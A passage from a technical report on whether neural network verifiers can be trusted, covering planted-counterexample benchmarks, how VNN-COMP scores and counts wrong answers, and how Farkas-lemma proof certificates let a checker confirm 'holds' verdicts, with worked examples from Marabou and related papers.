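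*Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. ACT also fuzzes the network, altering inputs and checking in parallel whether any of them violates the property. This can refute a false "holds", but only if violations occupy enough of the input set for a sample to hit one. To fuzz a verifier, the tester has to generate both networks and properties. Zhou and colleagues compare SoundnessBench to fuzzing and argue that small artificial problems are enough to expose bugs. But the correct answer to a randomly generated problem is not known in advance, so the tester still needs a planted counterexample, a second verifier or a check on the bounds.

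Some bounding rules are simple enough for a computer to prove correct. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing the rules a verifier uses to bound each kind of layer, and a tool that checks those rules. Its developers put random mistakes into the rules of existing verifiers, such as a minus in place of a plus or an upper bound in place of a lower one. The tool detected an error for every kind of operation they tried, usually in less than a second for basic operations.

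*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes ProveSound, a procedure that tries to prove that a rule is sound for every network within set limits. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values that, for most kinds of rule, a developer can use to build a network for which the rule is unsound. A successful proof covers all the networks within the limits, which no number of tests can do, but it applies only to the rule as written in ProveSound's input language. Someone who programs the same rule by hand for a graphics processor can still make a mistake, and the code that splits cases and combines results needs a separate check.

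### From a clean record to soundness

Suppose the vendor reports that its verifier gave no false "holds" on the 206 planted cases. If these were a random sample of the non-robust images the verifier will be given in use, the ministry could conclude with 95% confidence that the verifier wrongly approves fewer than about 1.5% of such images. Up to seven out of 500 non-robust images could still receive a certificate.

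Even that is too generous. The cases come from nine designs, and bugs tend to affect a whole type of layer, so the 206 successes are far from independent evidence. The networks have at most 75 inputs, whereas a full-size photograph has about 150,000. The benchmark would miss mistakes in handling large layers or layer types it doesn't include. An "unknown" also counts as a pass, although it doesn't show whether the bounds were right.

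A developer who knows the benchmark can pass it without making the verifier sound. The files are public, so a program could recognise them. Less obviously, it could start a search near each corner of a box, because every planted point lies near one. The networks with ten inputs have only 1,024 corners per box, so this search might find the hidden point. The verifier would then correctly answer "violated", but the benchmark would not have tested its bounding code.

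This can happen without dishonesty, because any improvement in attacks has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues advise retraining the networks whenever a new attack finds the planted points. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the version of SoundnessBench used in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 cases. That version contains two new networks built from standard linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, so it does not include average pooling or tanh, where the original benchmark had exposed bugs.

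The training method is public as well, so the ministry can train its own test networks with planted counterexamples and keep them secret. These networks should have the same layer types and number of classes as the vendor's, and the ministry should run the verifier with its attacks switched off. The tests should also include robust cases that the verifier can prove, since otherwise it might pass only because it proved nothing. If the verifier returns "holds" on even one planted case, and running the network confirms the counterexample, the ministry should reject all "holds" verdicts from that version until the developers have found the cause.

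## Wrong answers in the annual verifier competition

A vendor can also cite the public results of VNN-COMP, whose organisers run the leading verifiers on the same problems every summer and count the wrong answers. In 2026, thirteen verifiers competed on 3,373 problems grouped into 24 benchmarks, and six more benchmarks made up an extended track. The error counts depend heavily on how the organisers decide that an answer is wrong.

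### How an answer comes to count as wrong

According to Ladner and colleagues, a verifier earns 10 points for each correct verdict, whether "holds" or "violated", and loses 150 for each incorrect one. An "unknown", a crash or a timeout scores nothing. The organisers raised the penalty after 2022, and since 2025 they have given no bonus for speed. Each team picks one of several rented machines of equal cost and supplies its own settings.

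A verifier that answers "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check. If the counterexample passes, every verifier that answered "holds" loses 150 points. If it is missing or fails the check, the verifier that answered "violated" loses 150 points instead. If no verifier submits a valid counterexample, the organisers count every "holds" answer as correct.

A false "holds" verdict is therefore penalized only if a competitor finds a counterexample. In 2026, no verifier found a counterexample for any of the 484 problems in four of the 24 benchmarks. Verifiers received credit for 1,681 "holds" verdicts on those four benchmarks, about one in eight of the "holds" verdicts credited in the main track. Each would have counted as correct even if it were false. The four benchmarks include the vision transformers on which ACT answered "holds" 200 times.

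Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by including images with known adversarial examples, which might expose unsound verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept some of these images, about 18% of the total, when it selected images for a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

The points also make some guessing profitable. Let q be the chance that a "holds" verdict is false and that a competitor refutes it. The expected gain from answering "holds" instead of "unknown" is

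10(1 − q) − 150q,

which is positive as long as q is below 1/16. If competitors refute only half of the false verdicts, guessing pays until one guess in eight is false.

The final ranking further reduces the penalty for wrong answers. For each benchmark, the organisers express each verifier's points as a percentage of the best verifier's and replace negative totals with zero. Once a verifier has made enough mistakes to reach zero, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score.

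### Counterexamples that change with the hardware

Rounding also affects the check itself. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly and one allowing a small tolerance.

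The choice greatly affected the number of incorrect results but hardly affected the ranking. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, only NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, changed positions.

| Verifier | Incorrect results, zero tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
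| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The counts rise because a tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of those can be used to mark other verifiers' "holds" verdicts as wrong, even though some of those verdicts may be correct. For example, if the constant in the earlier network with two hidden neurons is set to 0.5000005, the smallest margin is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, at x = 0.5. The network is robust, and a sound verifier may answer "holds". But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, x = 0.5 passes as a counterexample, and the verifier loses 150 points for a correct proof.

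The right-hand column counts verdicts on properties that were violated or very nearly violated, so it is no better than the left-hand column as a count of unsound verdicts. The right-hand figures still matter to the ministry, because a deployed network that rounds differently from the model could fail in these cases.

### A tool that searches instead of proving

SobolBox has by far the highest counts in both columns, for a reason unrelated to rounding. Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar built it to look for counterexamples without analysing the network's neurons. It works in three steps:

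1. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed set, using a standard method called a Sobol sequence, and runs the network on them.
2. It takes the samples with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to push those outputs further.
3. If it has found a counterexample, it answers "violated". Otherwise it looks at the range of outputs it has seen and answers "holds" if nothing in that range breaks the property.

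The output range that SobolBox finds lies inside the true range, whereas a verifier's bounds enclose it. With the constant 0.4, the small network's margin is negative only for x between 0.4 and 0.6. A search over one input variable easily finds this dip, but a search over thousands of variables can miss a similar one. Das writes that SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound".

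The competition nevertheless counted 1,122 of these verdicts as correct in 2025 with zero tolerance, and 740 with the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The change in tolerance thus moved a net 382 verdicts from correct to incorrect. SobolBox's two error counts also differ by 382.

Even under the stricter check of counterexamples, guessing gained more points than it lost. If all 55 of SobolBox's errors were false "holds" verdicts, its "holds" verdicts would have gained 11,220 points and lost 8,250 before the organisers adjusted the scores for each benchmark. With the tolerance, they would have lost far more points than they gained.

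In 2026 SobolBox received credit for another 204 "holds" verdicts and shared first place on two benchmarks. All but one of the 204 were for networks with at most five inputs, where a search works well. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, three other verifiers decided every problem, and none of SobolBox's 115 "holds" verdicts turned out to be wrong. These results provide little evidence about its accuracy on networks with thousands of inputs, such as those that process camera images.

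Other entrants besides SobolBox may also report "holds" without a proof. NNV can use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that draws conclusions from sampled runs, and its team notes that this gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its successor, n2v, offers a similar method. The competition awards the same 10 points for a "holds" verdict whether it rests on a deductive proof, a statistical estimate or a failed search for a counterexample, so "correct" in its tables means only that nobody refuted the verdict.

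### The stricter rule of 2026

The organisers changed the check for 2026 because a property that holds as written may fail once a tolerance relaxes its conditions. One verifier could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers could be considered correct.

Under the new rule, the submitted input must lie exactly in the allowed set, and it refutes other verifiers' "holds" verdicts only if the organisers' own run violates the property exactly. If that run misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted the input still gets 10 points, but the input does not refute the other verdicts. If it misses by more, the verifier loses 150 points.

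A near miss earns points because a counterexample may be valid in the verifier's own arithmetic but fail narrowly in the organisers' run. Two verifiers can therefore contradict each other and both receive full points. This happened on a cruise-control benchmark in the extended track. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 problems, reporting that 34 properties held and giving counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each had at least one for a property that α,β-CROWN had reported as holding. None of the three lost points, which the rules allow only if those counterexamples were near misses.

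The new rule is better for the buyer because a tolerance can no longer turn a correct proof into an error. But it does not settle which computation the verdict describes. For example, with the constant 0.500000001, the small network is robust in exact arithmetic but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The organisers' run would count x = 0.5 as an exact counterexample, and a verifier that is sound for the real-number model would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, and that holding the software constant makes the outcome reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. The processor can also vary, because the organisers check each tool's counterexamples on the type of machine that its team chose.

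### The 2026 results

The table gives the results for the main track. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | "Holds" counted as correct | "Violated" counted as correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
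| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Penalties affected the ranking less than their number suggests. All 94 of NeuralSAT's penalties came from two benchmarks, and its score on each fell to zero. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on these 94 problems, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT. α,β-CROWN's single penalty came from the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed and which contains planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found more of these counterexamples than Vibecheck did, but the penalty gave Vibecheck the top score.

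### Which errors were false "holds" verdicts

The last column counts both false "holds" verdicts, which could lead to an unsafe network being used on the drone, and missing or invalid counterexamples, which the ministry could easily detect. The published table of individual problems marks each penalty with a cross but does not show its kind, which can only sometimes be inferred from the other verifiers' results. If no verifier found a valid counterexample to a problem, a penalized verifier must have claimed a violation. If one did, the penalty could be of either kind.

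Agate's 955 errors are probably nearly all faulty counterexamples. David Shriver, its developer, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid. The results fit this explanation:

- Agate received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark.
- On ACAS Xu, all 46 of its penalties fell on problems that other verifiers had shown to be violated, and there were only 47 such problems.
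- On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it received 661 penalties, and 662 of the properties were violated.
- On a benchmark of networks for computer systems it received one penalty, although α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties and nobody refuted any of them.

Agate may therefore have recognised nearly all of these violations correctly and still finished last. Shriver says that the bug is now fixed.

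Three of ACT's ten penalties fell on ACAS Xu problems that other verifiers had proved, so they were for claimed violations. The other seven came from a benchmark on distorted handwritten digits, where 64 properties held and 8 were violated. ACT proved all 64, so the seven penalties fell on violated properties and may be for false "holds" verdicts. If so, ACT wrongly approved seven of the eight violated properties, and there is little reason to trust its 200 "holds" verdicts on vision transformers, where nobody can contradict it.

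SobolBox's two penalties were also for properties that were violated. It answers "violated" only when its search has found a counterexample, so it probably answered "holds" incorrectly both times.

NeuralSAT received 86 of its penalties on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 problems in that benchmark, with 418 "holds" verdicts and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 properties that hold, so at most 28 of its penalties were for properties that hold. At least 58 were for violated properties, where it either answered "holds" or submitted a faulty counterexample. The totals give no such bounds for nnenum, which received 54 of its 58 penalties on safeNLP.

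SuperSimple's 14 penalties all came from SAT ReLU, the benchmark that encodes Boolean formulas. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting into cases. The competition credited it with 31 correct "holds" verdicts on SAT ReLU, which is suspicious because such a method should not be able to prove any.

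This happens because of how the formulas are converted to networks. In the construction described earlier, only the second output rules out setting every input to 0.5. Each term of that output has the form x − ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 0.5, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as high as 0.5, so the term can fall to 0. The relaxed network then appears to have a counterexample whether or not the formula is satisfiable, and a sound verifier that doesn't split has to answer "unknown".

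If the benchmark's networks follow this construction, SuperSimple's bounds must have been slightly wrong. Rounding is a likely cause, since the true bound lies exactly on the threshold. The 31 credited verdicts would then be right by luck, and the 14 penalties would be for false "holds" verdicts on satisfiable formulas. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, and α,β-CROWN gave false "holds" verdicts on the same benchmark in Tsao and Talbot's tests.

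If Agate's bug explains all its penalties, at most 177 of the competition's 1,135 errors were false "holds" verdicts. That would be about 1.3% of all "holds" verdicts submitted, but the count includes only false verdicts that a competitor refuted. The organisers publish each verifier's result files, so the ministry can look up the verdict behind any penalty its vendor's tool received.

### A verifier written with an AI assistant

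Vibecheck, which came second in both tracks, was only a few months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software people make by telling an AI what they want instead of writing the code themselves. It uses known techniques, including a MILP solver and bound propagation with tuned slopes. They think its branch-and-bound method for graphics processors may be new.

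Vibecheck gave no incorrect results and solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose methods researchers have developed over many years. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, which finished eleventh with 58 errors. Vibecheck's result shows that a small team with an AI assistant can now build a competitive verifier very quickly. A vendor may therefore offer a verifier that has no history of use and contains code no person has read closely.

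Vibecheck's 1,947 "holds" verdicts without an error are evidence of its soundness, but weaker evidence than the number might suggest. A verifier can give a false "holds" only on a violated property whose counterexample it has missed, and Vibecheck found a counterexample to nearly every property that any verifier refuted. Comparing the two verifiers' results on each benchmark shows at least 22 problems on which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck did not. Vibecheck would normally have lost points for a false "holds" on any of these. But 14 of the 22 come from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers on which Vibecheck proved nothing, which leaves about eight informative cases.

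Six of the eight come from SoundnessBench, with its hidden counterexamples. The same reasoning applies to every verifier with a strong attack, including α,β-CROWN.

A vendor who cites a competition result should also state which version of the verifier it used. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and asks people to use the main version for any other purpose, so the published results are for a version that vendors are not supposed to run. The version number alone is not enough to interpret a result, though. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT for 2025 and 2026, but its error count rose from 5 (with zero tolerance) to 94. If those entries are accurate, the difference came from the problems, the settings and the checking rules. The organisers already require a counterexample for every "violated" verdict, and they eventually want to require a proof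 for every "holds".

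## Proof certificates and how a checker uses them

With a *proof certificate*, a checker can confirm a "holds" verdict by simple arithmetic, without knowing how the verifier found the proof.

Solvers for Boolean formulas already produce such certificates. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with four clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". No assignment of true or false to x and y satisfies all four, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step derives x from the first two clauses. If x were false, the first clause would require y to be true, and the second would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction from x and the last two clauses. Each step lists the clauses it uses, in order, so the checker only has to follow the list.

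A vendor may offer other evidence instead of a certificate. The verifier's log might record that it split a problem into 40,000 pieces and found a positive limit on each. But if a bug produced a wrong limit, the log contains that limit too, and the ministry could find the error only by computing the limit again. Rerunning the verifier on the ministry's own computer would expose an invented result or a faulty machine, but it repeats every bug in the code and takes as long as the original run. A digital signature identifies who issued a file and shows that nobody has changed it since, but an honest vendor can still sign a false verdict.

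### Farkas' lemma

Certificates for ReLU networks mostly rely on a result that Gyula Farkas published in 1902 about systems of linear inequalities, such as 2x − b ≤ 1. If we multiply some of the inequalities by non-negative weights and add them up, every solution of the system also satisfies the sum. So if the variables cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.1, the system has no solution.

*Farkas' lemma* states that this method never fails: whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of weights produces such a contradiction. In matrix notation, the system Av ≤ c has no solution exactly when there is a vector w of non-negative weights with

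wᵀA = 0 and wᵀc < 0.

The weights serve as the proof, and the checker can test them with one weighted sum, even if finding them took a long computation. The checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma, that such weights rule out a solution. The harder half, that the weights always exist when there is no solution, matters to the vendor because it guarantees that every true verdict on a linear problem has a certificate.

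### A certificate for the small network

A ReLU is not linear, so the lemma applies only after the verifier has split the problem into linear cases or replaced some neurons with linear inequalities that they always satisfy. The small network from earlier requires both steps. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x − 1), and its margin is m = 0.6 − a + b.

The earlier proof split on b and used the upper side of a's triangle. Splitting on a gives a shorter certificate because the only facts it uses about b are that a ReLU's output is never below 0 and never below its input, which here is 2x − 1.

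- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and m = 0.6 + b. Since b ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.6.
- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and m = 0.6 − x + b. Half of b ≥ 0 plus half of b ≥ 2x − 1 gives b ≥ x − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1.

The certificate consists of the split on a, a weight of 1 on b ≥ 0 in the first case, and two weights of one half in the second. To put this in the form of Farkas' lemma, we assume the property fails, so m ≤ 0, and look for a contradiction. In the second case, m ≤ 0 becomes b − x ≤ −0.6.

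| Constraint when x ≥ 0 | Weight | Constraint times weight |
|---|---|---|
| −b ≤ 0 | ½ | −½b ≤ 0 |
| 2x − b ≤ 1 | ½ | x − ½b ≤ 0.5 |
| b − x ≤ −0.6 | 1 | b − x ≤ −0.6 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

In the first case, adding −b ≤ 0 and b ≤ −0.6 gives 0 ≤ −0.6. The checker goes through these steps:

1. It reads the network and the property from the ministry's own copies and writes out the constraints itself, including the assumption m ≤ 0.
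2. It confirms that a is a ReLU in this network and that the certificate has a case for each of its two phases.
3. It adds the consequences of the phase to each case: x ≤ 0 and a = 0, or x ≥ 0 and a = x.
4. It confirms that the certificate puts weights only on constraints from the checker's own list, and that no inequality has a negative weight, which would reverse it.
5. It computes the weighted sum and confirms that all the variables cancel.
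6. It confirms that the number on the right is negative.
7. It accepts the certificate if every case has passed.

These steps would catch several of the bugs described earlier. If a verifier skips a piece during branch and bound, the certificate lacks a case and fails at step 2. The checker would also have caught the verifier that returned only the result for the last class, by looking for a proof for every class listed in the property file.

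The weights also appear in bound propagation, which replaces b with a line α(2x − 1). This is the same as putting weight α on b ≥ 2x − 1 and 1 − α on b ≥ 0, so a verifier that tunes α by gradient descent is already computing part of a certificate.

### What happens to a bad certificate

Suppose a bug puts the whole weight on b ≥ 0 in the second case. The proof then gives only m ≥ 0.6 − x, and this lower bound falls to −0.4 at x = 1. To cancel x in the checker's sum, the certificate must now also use x ≤ 1 with a weight of 1, which gives 0 ≤ 0.4. The checker rejects the certificate because this inequality is true and so not a contradiction.

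The network is still robust, so a rejection does not show that the property fails. The vendor has to find better weights, but the ministry has not accepted anything false. Philipp likewise notes that rejecting correct certificates reduces a checker's coverage but never its soundness.

A correct checker never accepts a false claim, no matter how many weights a dishonest vendor tries. If the constant is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the margin at x = 0.5 is −0.1, so the claim is false. This point satisfies every constraint in the second case, so it also satisfies every weighted sum of them, and no weights can produce a contradiction. The two weights of one half now give 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true.

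The weights do not have to be optimal. With the constant back at 0.6, any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 on b ≥ 2x − 1 works, with the rest on b ≥ 0. For example, a weight of 0.49 leaves −0.02x in the sum, and adding 0.02 times x ≤ 1 cancels it and gives 0 ≤ −0.09. A verifier that rounds during its search can therefore still produce a valid certificate, as long as its weights are close enough.

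An accepted certificate proves the property for the real-number model. To also cover rounding on the drone, the ministry needs a proven allowance t for the deployed network's errors, such as the one Murray derived. The checker then assumes m ≤ t instead of m ≤ 0. For the small network, the weights of one half still give a contradiction for any t below 0.1.

### Proof trees in Marabou

Isac and colleagues had Marabou record its case splits in a *proof tree*. The root is the original problem, each branching point is a split, and each leaf holds evidence that its case contains no counterexample. Marabou finds this evidence with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the program builds the tree as it searches and can do so only when the user restricts it to a subset of its features.

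Marabou represents its constraints as equations, AV = 0, with a lower and an upper bound on every variable. Its certificates therefore use a variant of Farkas' lemma. Each leaf has one weight per equation, and the weights may be negative because an equation remains valid when multiplied by a negative number. The checker adds up the weighted equations and computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds. If this maximum is below zero, the left side cannot equal zero, so the case is impossible.

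Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs in a row:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(z₁), z₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(z₂).

A counterexample would be an input that makes y lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

- The first neuron is inactive, so z₁ ≤ 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- The first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so y = 0. This contradicts y ≥ 0.25 directly, so the leaf only names the variable.
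- Both neurons are active. The leaf gives the weights −2, 1 and −2 for the equations x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0, −2f₁ − z₂ = 0 and z₁ − f₁ = 0. Their sum is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0. Since x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≥ 0, the left side is at most −2.

The checker walks through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network and updates its equations and bounds.

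*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes a version of the format that is easier to check. For each ReLU, it adds a variable equal to the difference between the ReLU's output and its input. Making a neuron active then only requires setting this difference to zero, so the equations stay the same throughout the tree and only the bounds change. The format also allows a split on a single variable at any value, which is how verifiers split the inputs.

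### Derived bounds and lemmas

During one run, Marabou may tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times, using each new bound to derive others. Storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory, and many of the steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. Both refer to the bounds that the case started with.

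The weights in the third leaf above come from this bookkeeping. The first equation gives z₁ ≥ 1, with the weights 1, 0 and 0. Since f₁ = z₁ when the neuron is active, f₁ ≥ 1 too, with the weights 1, 0 and 1. The equation z₂ = −2f₁ then gives z₂ ≤ −2. Marabou justifies this bound by multiplying the previous weights by −2 and adding 1 for the second equation, which gives −2, 1 and −2. The weight vector has the same length however many steps led to the bound.

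After a split, Marabou uses the new bounds as starting points for the branch and resets their vectors to zero. The other vectors remain valid because a split can only tighten the bounds they refer to.

Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from a weighted sum of equations. Suppose a neuron's input and output both have an upper bound of 7, and Marabou then proves that the output is at most 5. The input must also be at most 5, since a ReLU's input never exceeds its output. The certificate records this step as a *lemma*. *PICID* (2025) calls the bound on the output the causing bound and the bound on the input the derived bound. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the lemma's proof consists of a Farkas vector for the causing bound and the rule that leads from it to the derived bound.

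The checker accepts only rules on a list agreed in advance. The 2022 version of Marabou's proof format has five for ReLUs:

| Causing bound | Derived bound |
|---|---|
| output ≥ k, with k > 0 | input ≥ k |
| input ≥ k, with k > 0 | output ≥ k |
| output ≤ k | input ≤ k |
| input ≤ k, with k ≤ 0 | output ≤ 0 |
| input ≤ k, with k > 0 | output ≤ k |

A lemma applies at the node where Marabou derived it and at every node below it. A reader can confirm these five rules from the graph of a ReLU. Any additional rule would become part of the trusted base, because a checker that uses a false rule could accept a false proof.

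### The test on collision-avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks, checking four properties on each, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned "holds" on 113 of them and produced proof trees for these with more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, roughly one in 19,000. A certificate fails if any of its leaves is rejected, so the certificates for 16 of the 113 queries failed. The other 97 (86%) passed. Most of these 16 queries had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query contained equations with very small coefficients, which are prone to rounding errors.

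The general-purpose logic solver cvc5, which uses sound arithmetic, showed in under 20 seconds each that none of the 77 rejected cases contained a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts on these cases were therefore right, even though its proofs were not. This suggests using a fast verifier for most cases and a slower exact solver for the few where rounding spoiled the proof.

However, the ministry would then have to trust cvc5 for those cases, and Philipp points out that such solvers have had soundness bugs too. Isac and colleagues propose that if the exact solver also produces a proof, Marabou can insert it into the tree in place of the faulty one.

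Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Isac and colleagues had turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs for their bounds, so this figure probably excludes the slowdown from disabling them. They report that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean it took either one third or two thirds of the time. They also say checking is usually considerably faster than solving the original query.

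The proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. If a bug in this step wrongly narrowed the range of an input, the proof tree could be valid but cover only the narrower range. The ministry's checker should therefore start from the original network and property files and reject any tree whose root doesn't match them. A verifier that preprocesses the problem must also justify those changes in the certificate.

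The ministry also has to run the checker itself. *Marabou 2.0* describes a checker that is part of Marabou's own code and starts automatically when the search ends. If the vendor only reports that this check succeeded, the ministry has another verdict without evidence.

### Removing rounding from the check

Isac and colleagues' checker uses floating-point arithmetic. It avoids division, which makes it more stable, but it still rounds sums and products, so in principle it could accept a leaf whose weighted sum only appears negative. The 97 successful checks are therefore good but not quite conclusive evidence for the proofs.

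A checker can avoid rounding errors by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. The sum or product of two fractions is another fraction, and comparing two fractions requires only whole-number multiplication. Checking a certificate involves only addition, multiplication and comparison, so the checker never has to round. The earlier sum that 32-bit arithmetic turned from −0.5 into +0.5 comes out as −0.5 regardless of the order in which the terms are added.

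The checker can also read the network exactly, because every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. A file that stores 0.6 in the 32-bit format contains 5,033,165/8,388,608, or about 0.600000024. The checker has to use this number, because if an export tool writes "0.6" into the certificate's version of the problem, the proof applies to a slightly different network.

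Exact fractions are too slow for most of the search because the simplex method repeatedly rewrites its equations, and the divisions involved make the fractions longer. The checker, by contrast, needs only one weighted sum per leaf. Desmartin and colleagues compared an exact checker with Marabou's own on 456 proofs for two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs and one with 32. Both checkers accepted every proof. Marabou's took 0.03 seconds or less on average, while the exact one took about 25 seconds, between four and five times as long as finding the proofs. They attribute part of the difference to storing data in lists, which a faster design could avoid. They had switched off the lemmas, so the test covered only splits and Farkas vectors.

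The method requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The tanh of a rational number is usually irrational, so a certificate for a tanh network would need proven bounds on tanh. Isac and colleagues left functions like tanh to later work.

### The rational certificates of December 2025

Two papers by one author, Chandrasekhar Gokavarapu, set out how to build a whole verifier around exact certificates. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, adds a second kind of certificate, which proves a bound instead of a contradiction. To prove that gᵀv ≤ τ follows from Av ≤ c, it gives non-negative weights w with

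wᵀA = gᵀ and wᵀc ≤ τ.

In the small network, two weights of one half prove x − b ≤ 0.5 in this way. Such certificates are useful for the triangle relaxation because the upper side of the triangle depends on the limits l and u for the neuron's input. If either limit is wrong, the triangle may exclude values that the neuron can take. With a certificate for each limit, the checker can confirm both and then compute the triangle from them. Isac and colleagues' proofs did not yet cover this kind of reasoning.

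Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables can always be proved with at most d + 1 non-zero weights, however many constraints there are. The second case of the small network has two variables, x and b, and uses exactly three weights. If all the coefficients are fractions, the weights can be fractions too. Multiplying the weights by a common factor turns them into whole numbers (½, ½ and 1 become 1, 1 and 2), which makes the file more compact without affecting the proof.

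One of the paper's own examples shows why a checker is useful. Its constraints are x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4, which together imply z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½. The example then assumes z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12 and gives the weights 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 as a proof of contradiction. These weights do not cancel x₁ and x₂, so the paper's checker would reject the proof. The weights ¼, ¼, 1, 1 and 1 would work, giving 0 ≤ −1/12. As with Marabou's 77 leaves, the claim was true and only its proof was wrong.

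The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes how a verifier could reuse certificates during its search. If the verifier has proved a limit in each branch of a split, the weaker limit holds for both branches. For the small network, the limits 0.6 and 0.1 combine into m ≥ 0.1 for the whole range. If a certificate shows that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, the verifier can skip that combination elsewhere in the tree. The paper also shows that the time to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

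In its worked example, the property is y ≤ 1, but the certificate only rules out y ≥ 1.1, so it proves y < 1.1, a gap that a buyer could easily miss. Gokavarapu left the gap on purpose, because the exact violation, y > 1, is a strict inequality and this form of certificate handles only non-strict ones (≤ and ≥). Robustness avoids the problem because a counterexample is any input with m ≤ 0, which is already non-strict. For other properties, the ministry should compare the condition it asked about with the one the certificate refutes.

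Neither paper comes with software or benchmark results. Farkas' lemma and the triangle relaxation were already well known, and Marabou had produced proof trees three years earlier. The papers' main contribution is a precise specification that other developers could implement for different verifiers. The limit of d + 1 weights applies to each leaf separately and does not reduce the number of leaves. The value of d includes the variables for the hidden neurons.

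## The cost of proofs for larger networks

Marabou first produced proof trees for networks of 300 neurons, and it is much slower than the verifiers that win competitions. Those verifiers run bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors and normally output only a verdict. To get proofs for an image classifier, the ministry needs either a fast verifier that records the steps behind its verdicts or a proof-producing verifier that can handle larger networks.

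### What a fast verifier would have to record

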